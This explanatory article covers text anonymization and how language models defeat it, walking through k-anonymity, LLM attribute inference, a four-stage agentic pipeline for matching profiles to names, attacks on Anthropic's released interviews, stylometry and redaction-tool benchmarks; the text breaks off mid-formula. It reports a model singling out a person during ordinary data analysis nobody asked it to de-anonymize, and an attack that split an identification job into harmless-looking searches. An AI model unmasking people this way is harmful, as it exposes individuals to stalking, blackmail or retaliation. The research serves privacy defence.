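# Using AI to protect privacy against AI, and the limits of automated redaction

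## What does it take to make a text anonymous?

Text anonymization means changing a document so that other people can use it without finding out whom it is about. Hospitals do this to clinical notes before researchers see them, courts do it to rulings, and AI companies do it to conversations between people and chatbots. German courts still anonymize rulings by hand, which is slow. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) links this to the fact that only 2% of their rulings are made public. Software has been able to find names, addresses and phone numbers since the 1990s, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do this too. But these models can also undo anonymization, because even when a text contains no names, they can often work out who is speaking from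 details that nobody thought to remove.

Suppose a researcher asks a nurse how she uses AI at work, and she answers:

> I'm Helen Marsh, I'm 46, and I've been a nurse in Alder Falls since my maternity leave ended. I was on shift the night the river came into the clinic. These days a chatbot drafts my letters to families and I fix the tone.

Redaction means removing or masking the identifying passages and leaving the rest of the text as it was:

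> I'm [NAME], I'm [AGE], and I've been a nurse in [PLACE] since my maternity leave ended. I was on shift the night the river came into the clinic. These days a chatbot drafts my letters to families and I fix the tone.

Software for anonymizing text usually uses entity masking, which looks for fixed categories (names, places, dates, numbers) and masks each match. The sentence about the river contains nothing from those categories, so the software leaves it unchanged.

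Pseudonymization replaces the identifiers with invented ones or with codes:

> I'm Carol Whitby, I'm 44, and I've been a nurse in Stonebridge since my maternity leave ended. I was on shift the night the river came into the clinic. These days a chatbot drafts my letters to families and I fix the tone.

The text still reads naturally when Helen becomes Carol, and an outsider can't tell which details are real. Whoever made the swap may keep a list that links Carol back to Helen, though Ochs and Habernal reserve the word for swaps where nobody keeps such a list.

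A rewriting anonymizer is a language model that rephrases a text so that readers can no longer infer the personal details:

> I work in health care and have been in the same job for many years, including through an emergency. These days a chatbot drafts some of my letters and I fix the tone.

The answer no longer mentions the flood, but it no longer mentions the nurse either, so it has lost most of its value for a study of how nurses use AI.

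Strictly speaking, anonymization is the result that all these techniques aim for, which is that nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. This is close to the legal test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The redactor is the person or tool that protects the text, and the attacker is whoever tries to find out whom the text is about.

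### Why removing the name is not enough

Helen's name is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself, as are phone numbers and email addresses. Her age, job and home town are indirect identifiers, which many people share but which can single her out in combination. Whether a detail is a direct or indirect identifier depends on the setting. The ICO gives the example of a surname like Smith, which may identify one person in an office but not in a whole country.

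The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney gave the classic demonstration in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). She bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Many states shared or sold hospital records that left out names but listed diagnoses, often with ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both files could match them on those three details. Using 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, had a combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex that probably nobody else shared.

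A rough calculation in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) shows why the figure is plausible. A lifespan of 78 years has 28,470 possible birth dates, which makes 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex, but an average ZIP code has only 9,330 people. Most combinations therefore match no one in the ZIP code, and many of the others match only one person.

The exact percentage is in dispute. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's analysis and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990, but could not explain the difference from Sweeney's figure because her paper gave too little detail about its method. Golle's lower figure, which is still most of the population, is probably safer to quote because others can replicate it. Making one detail vaguer can protect many people if the redactor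 picks the right detail. Golle found that giving only the year of birth instead of the full date cuts the uniquely identifiable share from 63% to 0.2%.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed how to find a known person's record in the data. Its algorithm compares the few ratings an attacker knows about with every record and gives each record a score. Obscure films add more to the score than blockbusters, because fewer people have seen them. The algorithm declares a match only if the best record scores much higher than the second best, and otherwise reports that the person isn't there.

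Eight film ratings were enough to single out 99% of records in the Netflix file, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films in public, and found two of them in the Netflix file with very high statistical confidence. The private ratings hinted at one man's politics and religious views. The trial was small, and the two researchers call it a proof of concept.

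Sweeney's three details at least come from a short list that a hospital can check, but no such list exists for films. Any title the attacker knows about becomes an identifier for that one subscriber, and the publisher can't know in advance which titles those will be. An interview has the same problem. Helen might mention a flood, a rare dog or a dispute with a landlord, and somebody might recognize any one of them.

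### Counting who is left

One can estimate how many people fit a set of details by multiplying the population by the share of people who match each detail. The United States had roughly 310 million people in 2010, and Golle counted 33,233 ZIP code areas. This example assumes that Alder Falls is an average ZIP code area, uses 78 equally common ages, as Cook does, and assumes for illustration that one person in a hundred is a nurse.

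| Detail | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the country | all | 310,000,000 |
| Lives in this ZIP code area | 1 in 33,233 | 9,330 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 4,665 |
| Is 46 | 1 in 78 | 60 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 0.6 |

Four ordinary details reduce the expected number of matching people from 310 million to less than one. A woman who fits all four has a slightly better than even chance of being the only person who does.

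The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help you guess the others. Helen's aren't, because most nurses are women of working age. Perhaps three in a hundred 46-year-old women are nurses, which triples the result to 1.8. Using the average ZIP code also makes the result too low, because most people live in larger ones. Golle counted directly from census tables and found that the typical American under 50 was in a group of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and birth year, compared with 60 in the table above. With both corrections, Helen is one of about six people who share her details.

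Language models also make the mistake of treating traits as independent when they estimate how many people fit a description. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) describe a writer who mentions being autistic and having social anxiety. The model used the general population's 10% rate of social anxiety, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%. Errors of this kind make the group of people who fit the description look smaller than it is. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, defend them as erring on the side of caution.

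That defence works only when the details tend to occur together. When they rarely do, multiplying overestimates the size of the group, and the person is easier to identify than the calculation implies. There are plenty of chief executives, women and 30-year-olds, but very few people who are all three. Sweeney found a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mostly of a retirement community, with fewer than twelve residents under 65. A 35-year-old man living there would have had almost no neighbours of his age and sex, however common 35-year-old men are nationally.

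The number at the bottom of the table is usually called k. A text is k-anonymous if at least k people fit the details that remain in it. The idea began with tables of records, where the owner makes the columns less precise until every row looks like at least k − 1 others. A common choice is k = 5, which gives an attacker who has used every remaining detail at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right person. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this value in *RAT-Bench*, a benchmark for anonymization tools. They take it from official advice, such as that of England's health service, but call it lenient, citing a United Nations guideline that accepts a risk of at most 5%, which would mean k = 20.

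By the corrected estimate, Helen's answer with only the name removed would just pass at k = 5 if it didn't mention the flood. No census table lists who was on shift that night, but probably only one 46-year-old nurse in Alder Falls was, which lowers k to 1.

For free text, k (the number of people who match the details) is always an estimate, because nobody has a table of everyone who might have written the text. Zheng and colleagues had a language model split each text into separate details, decide which details depend on which, recall what share of people each one fits, and multiply the shares. For 73% of the texts, the result was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure. Without these steps, the same model did worse, and it once estimated k at 2,500,000 for a post whose true value was 1.

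Even an accurate k doesn't fully protect privacy. If k is five and all five candidates have the same illness, an attacker learns the diagnosis without working out which of them the text describes. Any value of k also depends on a guess about which details the attacker can check. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published output can depend on any one protected input, doesn't require that guess.

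### Guessing facts and naming people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes unmasking someone in two steps: profiling the person from what they wrote, then matching the profile to a known identity. The first step, attribute inference, means guessing a fact about a person from what a text implies. The redacted version of Helen's answer doesn't state her sex, but "maternity leave" reveals it. Re-identification takes both steps and ends with a particular name.

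Studies measure different ones, and it is easy to read a result about the first as a result about the second. The attacker in Krčo and colleagues' benchmark guesses attributes. If it recovers a direct identifier such as a phone number, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise a statistical model of the US population supplies the odds that the correct guesses would single that person out. Nobody goes looking for the person, who in any case has an invented name. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, by contrast, wrote 822 synthetic interviews around the public details of real people and counted a success only when the attacking model named the right one. They sort its answers into four outcomes. The tally here is invented:

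| Outcome | What the attacker answers about Helen | Out of 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Helen Marsh | 30 |
| False positive | the name of some other nurse | 10 |
| Generic | "a nurse in a town that flooded" | 25 |
| No candidate | no guess | 35 |

Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that it correctly identifies. If an attacker has 100 targets, names 40 of them and gets 30 right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%. An attacker can usually trade recall for precision by guessing only when it is confident. Precision matters more to a blackmailer, who needs only a few identifications but must be sure of them. Someone hunting for a particular whistleblower cares more about recall, because it reflects the odds of finding that person.

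*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a later test by Sweeney on volunteers who had put their genomes online. Of these, 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of them. 97% of those names were right (precision), so the team correctly named about 40% of the 579 (recall). Recall was well below the 87% and 63% estimates of how many people are unique in the census, perhaps because an attacker can't name a unique person who is missing from the attacker's lists.

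Papers about redaction tools also use "recall" for the share of identifiers a tool finds and removes. Krčo and colleagues object to using recall to measure safety because it gives every identifier the same weight. A tool can score well by catching every mention of sex and marital status, even if it misses the birth dates.

The redactor also has to watch utility, which is how much of what made the text worth sharing survives. Deleting the whole interview would protect Helen perfectly but leave nothing to study. Some researchers measure utility by how closely the wording matches the original, others by whether a later task, such as sorting medical reports, can still be done with the redacted text. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, points out that studies tend to measure detection, utility and re-identification on different documents, so nobody can say how much of one a given tool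 gives up for another.

### Who might be looking

Attackers with little technical skill often know the most about the person they are trying to identify. A colleague of Helen's who reads the redacted interview needs only the sentence about the river to recognize her. The ICO tells organizations to consider what doctors, family members, friends and colleagues already know, and Narayanan and Shmatikov thought that one chat about films at the office water cooler might be enough to find a co-worker's Netflix record. A low k also indicates a risk from people like these. Zheng and colleagues stress that k = 1 means that somebody who knows the circumstances could recognize the writer, not that anyone on the internet could.

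Companies know less about Helen's life but hold records that the public can't see, such as purchases, device codes and search histories. When the internet company AOL published search logs in 2006 with numbers in place of user names, journalists identified some users from their queries alone, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining de-identification*. A state can also use a legal order to get records from others, such as the clinic's shift roster for the night of the flood.

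A stranger starts with only the text and the web. Under British guidance, organizations should test their data against a "motivated intruder", whom the law firm Boyes Turner describes as someone reasonably competent who has internet access and is willing to ask around. Most people used to be protected from such a stranger mainly because identifying them took too long to be worth it. Much of that work can now be done unaided by a search agent, a language model that runs its own web searches and uses the results to choose what to look up next. Lermen and colleagues gave one full internet access and tested it on pseudonymous online profiles and interview transcripts. They estimate that the work it did would take a dedicated human investigator hours. In Helen's case, the first search would be for a clinic that flooded at night.

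## How do language models work out who is behind a text?

Researchers measured attribute inference, the first step towards naming a writer, several years before they measured the whole attack. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this first step with an invented comment modelled on real ones from the discussion site Reddit. The writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no place, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for this unusual manoeuvre.

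For the main test, the researchers themselves read the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and noted what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, job, income and location. They could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the models got only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the human answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). Nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users, so these figures measure agreement with human readers and can't show that the model was better than them.

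Using GPT-4 to read the profiles was much cheaper than having people read them. The human reading took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or four cents per profile.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial entity masking tool from Microsoft, which removed every place, age, date, organization and number it detected. GPT-4 still got the location right 55% of the time, down from 86%. Masking helped most where people had stated a fact outright. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the attributes that the human readers had found easiest, but by only 8 points on the hardest.

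### From a profile to a name

Lermen and colleagues built a system for the second step, matching a profile to a particular person, with four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In their main experiment, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A stalker or an employer who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account is in the same position.

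In the extract stage, a language model reads everything an account has posted and condenses it into a short profile. From Helen's interview, it might record that she is a nurse, has a child, and works at a clinic that once flooded at night.

The search stage narrows down the candidates. A model turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing these lists is fast even with millions of candidates, and the system keeps the 100 closest matches. The right account is often among them but not ranked first.

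In the reason stage, a cheap model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. A stronger model then compares the two profiles in detail. For instance, it can find that two accounts share an employer and a hobby but contradict each other about where their owners went to university.

Finally, in the calibrate stage, the attacker decides which proposed matches to trust. Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a threshold.

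With the threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, search alone found 4.4% of the targets, and adding the reason stage raised this to 45.1%. A version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method, adapted to jobs, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. At 90% precision, the reason stage only roughly doubled the share found, from 26.3% to 54.2%. Search alone therefore finds many of the right accounts but doesn't reliably separate them from the wrong ones. The model that checks each match also supplies the confidence score, which probably accounts for much of the tenfold gain at 99% precision.

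A second experiment separates the two effects. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match each user's two parts among 10,000 candidates.

| Stages used | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
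| Extract, search and reason | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| All four | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Calibration adds more than reasoning does here. The researchers had a model rank the proposed matches by comparing two at a time and choosing the more plausible one, as in a chess tournament, instead of asking it for a confidence score. This only works for an attacker with many targets at once, because someone looking for one person has no other matches to compare against.

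People who write more are much easier to identify. In a third experiment, which linked accounts using only the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Recall falls only modestly as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn experiment, it fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

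All of this assumes that the attacker already has a list of candidates, whereas the search agent has to find them on the open web. Lermen and colleagues gave it the profiles of 338 Hacker News users, and it correctly named 226 of them (67%) at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per person.

Before the agent saw these profiles, a language model had removed the direct identifiers. It deleted each person's name, personal web addresses, social media handles and links to code they had published, and it made the names of projects they had founded vaguer. It kept universities, hobbies, local cafés and the names of colleagues. The experiment therefore also tested this kind of redaction, which left two thirds of the people identifiable. A model told to remove indirect identifiers as well might have done better.

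The 338 were also easy targets. The researchers knew who they were only because these users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which people who want to stay anonymous don't do. The agent did less well on two small sets of Reddit users, naming 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice at 90% precision. Without direct identifiers, the career posts were often generic.

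### When most targets can't be matched

In most of these experiments, every target had a match somewhere among the candidates. Real attackers can't count on that, since many people have no public profile to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who can be matched at all. Among these matchable targets, the true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share the attacker names correctly, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share the attacker names wrongly. Any name given for an unmatchable target is wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker gives a name.

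Suppose an attacker has 100,000 targets, correctly names 45% of those who can be matched, and makes each kind of error 1% of the time. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Half can be matched | One in 1,000 can be matched |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with a match | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct names | 22,500 | 45 |
| Wrong names for targets with a match | 500 | 1 |
| Wrong names for targets without one | 500 | 999 |
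| Precision | 95.7% | 4.3% |

The attacker is equally skilled in both columns, but 22 of every 23 names in the second are wrong. This gives the targets some protection, because the attacker can't tell which 45 names are correct, but it doesn't help the 1,000 people wrongly linked to somebody else's medical history or opinions.

An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that their attack, without the tournament, would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is unreliable because the test included only 5,000 unmatchable users. At one match per 10,000 targets, a single wrong name among those users would cut precision to about 4%, so the 9% must come from a threshold at which the attack made no such errors. Keeping 90% precision would require a true error rate of about one in a million,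 which a sample of 5,000 can't establish.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI had interviewed 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 other workers, and Anthropic had redacted the transcripts before releasing them.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, showed that this wasn't enough for some of the scientists. The interviewer had asked them to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and a project that has led to a paper leaves a public record. A model first picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. A search agent then looked for the publication behind each one and rated its confidence in the match. It was very confident about seven. Li compared these transcripts with the publications by hand and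 accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Finding the paper doesn't always identify the person interviewed. Some of the six had described a thesis, which has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the transcript also reveals who did what. In several cases, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the details that made the project recognizable. Some interviewees had criticized their colleagues or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow, so being named could hurt them.

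Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further as of early January 2026.

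Lermen and colleagues attacked the same interviews about a month later. They tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed past research. Their agent proposed 11 names, but two contradicted the transcripts, leaving nine. Two later studies, both co-authored by Li, covered all 1,250 transcripts. Wen and Li found 43 matches, asking openly for the interviewee's name in one attack and splitting the job into harmless-looking searches in another. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53.

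The number of people matched rose from 6 to 9, then 43, then 53, mostly because the later studies looked at more people rather than because the attackers improved. The first two studies covered only scientists with research to discuss and matched about a quarter of them (25% and 27%). The later two included everyone and matched 3.4% and 4.2%. These rates are lower because most workers don't publish papers about their jobs, so there is less for a search to find.

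The studies also used different models and checking procedures, and they counted different things. The 53 include cases where the attack only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors, which may explain part of the gap to 43. Most importantly, none of the researchers had a list of the real names, so they judged each match by how well a public record fitted the transcript. Lermen and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify either their own count or Li's. Wen and Li therefore went on to write synthetic interviews about people whose names they knew.

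### Names that turn up during other work

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wanted to identify someone. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would also identify people when the user had only asked for ordinary data analysis. The researchers gave models pairs of small invented tables, one anonymized and one with customer numbers or other identities. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. In one case, the user wanted to know whether customers who write reviews also spend more. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model pointed out the shared person at any time in the conversation.

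When the user did not openly ask for the person who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, still identified them in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue in the tables. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25% of cases. GPT-5 was clearly able to make the connection, since it found the person 80% to 90% of the time when the user openly asked.

The tasks didn't strictly require singling anyone out, since GPT-5 completed most of them while rarely doing so. They may have encouraged it, though, because the researchers chose tasks that needed both tables, and lining up the rows is a natural way to start. The tables had only ten rows each and there were 20 cases per kind of clue, so the exact percentages matter less than the large difference between the two models. A hospital analyst who uploads two files to look for a trend could learn a patient's identity without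 asking for it.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack, this time explicitly asking the models to find the person. They gave the models a few ratings with errors added and a pool of 1,000 subscribers. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the original method both found about 99% of the targets. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, and the original method found 56.0%, or 60.2% with a looser setting for dates, so not every model does better than the original method. But the attacker no longer has to design an algorithm, because the models worked from a plain description of what to compare and wrote whatever code they needed.

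On real text, the results depended on how much the text revealed. The researchers chose 40 people from the AOL search logs whose searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and a search agent found names for 10 of them. The agent also went through 30 personal ChatGPT conversations, collected within a group of at most 12 people, and named one person. The researchers knew the group's members and could confirm that this name was right. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the writer down to a broad category of people.

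### Recognizing the writer from the writing

A redactor could remove every fact about Helen and still leave her writing habits. Stylometry, the study of writing style, uses such habits to work out who wrote a text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, showed that language models pick up on style. They trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight authors, then measured how well each model predicted text it hadn't seen. Each model predicted its own author's writing best. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

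Some methods must be trained on a large sample of writing from every suspect. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that doesn't need this training. Ordinary software measures features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. A language model then describes the tone and judges whether two texts have the same author.

The newest models may not need a second text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web search, a list of candidates or writing samples. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer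 for 55% of the reviews. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, up from 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older.

Fable 5.2's confidence is also a good indicator of whether its answer is right. On the recent public texts, 87% of its answers with a confidence of 25% or more were correct.

Success depends heavily on how familiar the model already is with the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no earlier posts there. Desai and colleagues also had it rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by those it rated as unfamiliar. For now, this attack poses little risk to somebody like Helen, who has published little or nothing,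 but much more to a prolific blogger who gives an anonymous interview, even if the redactor removes every biographical detail. Deleting the blog wouldn't help against models already trained on it.

Content contributes to these results as well as style. A review contains opinions about methods and earlier papers that can point to a specialist whatever the wording. Fable 5.2 named 80% of journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. To test how much depends on wording, Desai and colleagues told another model to paraphrase the texts, disguising the style but keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews, where wording seems to matter a lot. Paraphrasing did much less to hide well-known fiction writers. For 34 stories by writers Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named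 the right writer for 32 before paraphrasing and for 27 or 28 afterwards.

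## How well do tools that look for names and numbers protect?

Entity masking is fast and cheap, and a hospital can run it on its own computers. Microsoft's *Presidio*, a widely used example, is free software that developers build into their own systems. It finds passages that look like identifiers, then replaces them.

### How entity masking works

Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the guide to the first stage, describes a set of recognizers, each of which detects one or more kinds of identifier. The simplest look for patterns, such as the @ sign in the middle of an email address or the five digits of a US ZIP code. Some numbers also have a built-in check. The last digit of a credit card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so software can rule out most long numbers that only look like card numbers.

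*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) notes in a comparison of redaction tools that patterns work badly for names, which vary too much to list. To find names, Presidio uses a tagger, a small model trained on text in which people had labelled the names of persons, places and organizations. The tagger uses a word's form and the words around it, so it can recognize a name that was not in its training text. In "I suspect Professor Plum, in the Dining Room", one of Microsoft's examples, it labels Plum as a person and "the Dining Room" as a location. The second label is useless for privacy, but the phrase appears where a place name often would.

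Presidio gives each match a confidence score, which goes up if a related word is nearby. Any five digits could be a ZIP code, so Microsoft's example pattern starts at only 0.01. In "My zip code is 90210", the word "zip" raises the score to 0.4. The user sets the minimum score a match needs before Presidio masks it.

Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* lists several kinds of replacement for the second stage. By default, Presidio replaces the identifier with a label such as PERSON or PHONE_NUMBER. It can also delete the identifier, cover some of its characters with asterisks, or encrypt it so that someone with the key can restore it. This stage can't repair mistakes from the first one. If the tagger recognizes only "Inigo" in "Inigo Montoya", the surname stays in the text.

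### Why the usual score misleads

Researchers usually score such a tool by its recall, the share of marked identifiers that it finds. Its precision is the share of masked passages that really were identifiers. Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* recommends a combined score that gives more weight to recall, because a missed identifier usually does more harm than a needless mask:

F₂ = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

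Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a tool that masks every word has a recall of 100%. Presidio came close to doing this with dates in tests described in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026). It caught every personal date, but only 13% of the dates and times it masked were personal, which gives an F₂ of 0.43. It handled email addresses perfectly but found only 52% to 62% of locations, so an average over all these types would be a poor measure of how well it handles any one of them.

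A tool's score on one kind of text is also a poor guide to its performance on another. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined tutoring transcripts that a data provider had already redacted with Presidio. A language model and human reviewers found 159 names that Presidio had missed. They also judged that 93% of the passages masked as phone numbers weren't personal, as a string of digits in a maths lesson is usually part of the exercise.

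Even an accurate recall figure covers only the passages that somebody marked, and a reader can learn things from the rest of the text. A ruling about a teacher's dismissal, for example, has to describe that dismissal even if every name is masked. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reader could learn from 144 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, using a list of facts about everyone mentioned in them, such as age, occupation and nationality. A trained tagger masked every mention of 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still work out about two thirds of the facts from the masked rulings.

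The danger is probably somewhat smaller than that result suggests. The facts include people's sex, which doesn't identify anyone by itself, and the court publishes its rulings, so the model may have seen the unmasked versions in training. On short invented online posts, which no model could have memorized in this way, the attacker recovered about 40% of the facts, even though the tagger caught fewer of the identifiers.

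### Testing whether people can still be singled out

RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues published in February 2026, scores a tool by how many people an attacker can still single out after redaction. The texts are synthetic, but the people in them have realistic combinations of details because the researchers draw each person from US census survey data. They choose five of nine indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, occupation, race and home state, and keep the person only if those five would single them out from the whole US population with more than 90% certainty. They then add one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an address. Finally, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, writes a conversation that reveals all six details. The setting is a doctor's appointment, a meeting or a chat with an AI.

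The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. In the easy texts, people give each detail in its standard form, such as "305-555-0198". In the hard texts, they give it in an unusual form, such as "305 euhm 555 0198". In the implicit texts, the reader has to infer the detail. For example, someone who catches the BART to work probably lives in California, because BART is the San Francisco area's rail network. The implicit texts contain no direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, because people don't hint at those.

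GPT-4.1 attacks the redacted text and succeeds if it recovers the direct identifier or narrows the possible matches to fewer than five people in the United States. The table shows the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better. Azure here means Microsoft's commercial cloud service for detecting personal information, and Textwash is another entity masking tool. In the last row, GPT-4.1 does the redacting, using a short prompt from Anthropic to replace all personally identifying information with XXX.

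| Redactor | Easy | Hard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |

In the easy texts, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the attacker usually succeeded by combining indirect ones. Entity masking typically has no category for marital status or education, so these details stay in the text. The tools also had plain failures, such as when Presidio masked the city in "240 W 55th St, New York, NY 10019" but left the street address and the ZIP code.

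In the hard texts, even direct identifiers are left unmasked. Entity masking tools are poor at recognizing phone numbers read out in words or names spelled letter by letter. GPT-4.1 handles these forms better but inconsistently, and it too failed to remove a spoken phone number that began "five zero three".

The low figures in the implicit column are mostly due to the attacker's limited ability to infer identities. GPT-4.1 singled out only 32% of people from the unredacted implicit texts. Presidio and Textwash made practically no difference to that figure, so they would probably do much worse against an attacker better at inference.

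Azure has the best results on explicit details, but it also masks a lot of harmless text. In an example from Krčo and colleagues, "None for me!" became "N*** for me!" and "know" became "k***". Azure had presumably flagged "one" as a number and "now" as a time, and the masking then replaced those letters everywhere, even inside other words. This looks like a flaw in how the benchmark applied Azure's results. If so, Azure's output is more readable in practice than in the benchmark, and perhaps slightly less safe.

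Naming all 15 types of detail in GPT-4.1's prompt helped somewhat. On 50 of the texts, it cut the attacker's success from 30% to 14% on easy texts, but only from 56% to 42% on hard ones and from 18% to 16% on implicit ones. Iterative rewriting worked even better when its instructions listed the right details.

Krčo and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark a worst case. They chose people with rare combinations of details, and most real texts don't contain six identifying details in 1,000 words. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary interview. They are more useful for comparing tools, but with 100 texts per level, a gap like the one between Presidio's 41% and Textwash's 39% is too small to show which tool is better.

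Presidio did much worse in Spanish and Chinese than in English. On easy texts for a smaller group of 50 people, the attack succeeded after Presidio's redaction in 48% of English cases, 88% of Spanish ones and 86% of Chinese ones. Across the three languages, the attack's success rate was 14% to 16% after redaction by Azure and 24% to 26% after redaction by GPT-4.1. Krčo and colleagues attribute Presidio's worse results to weaker taggers for other languages. Its setup may also have contributed, since Microsoft tells users who add a language to adapt the pattern recognizers as well, and the researchers mention changing only the tagger.

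*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, which extends RAT-Bench to Malaysia, reports similar results. Two language models used as redactors cut the attacker's success on explicit details to between 23% and 29% in both Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia. The other tools either left the risk high or masked far too much, especially in Bahasa Malaysia.

### How misses add up

A document usually contains many identifiers, and one that slips through may be enough to name the person. Suppose that a tool misses each identifier with probability p, independently of the others. It catches any one of them with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore

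1 − (1 − p)^n

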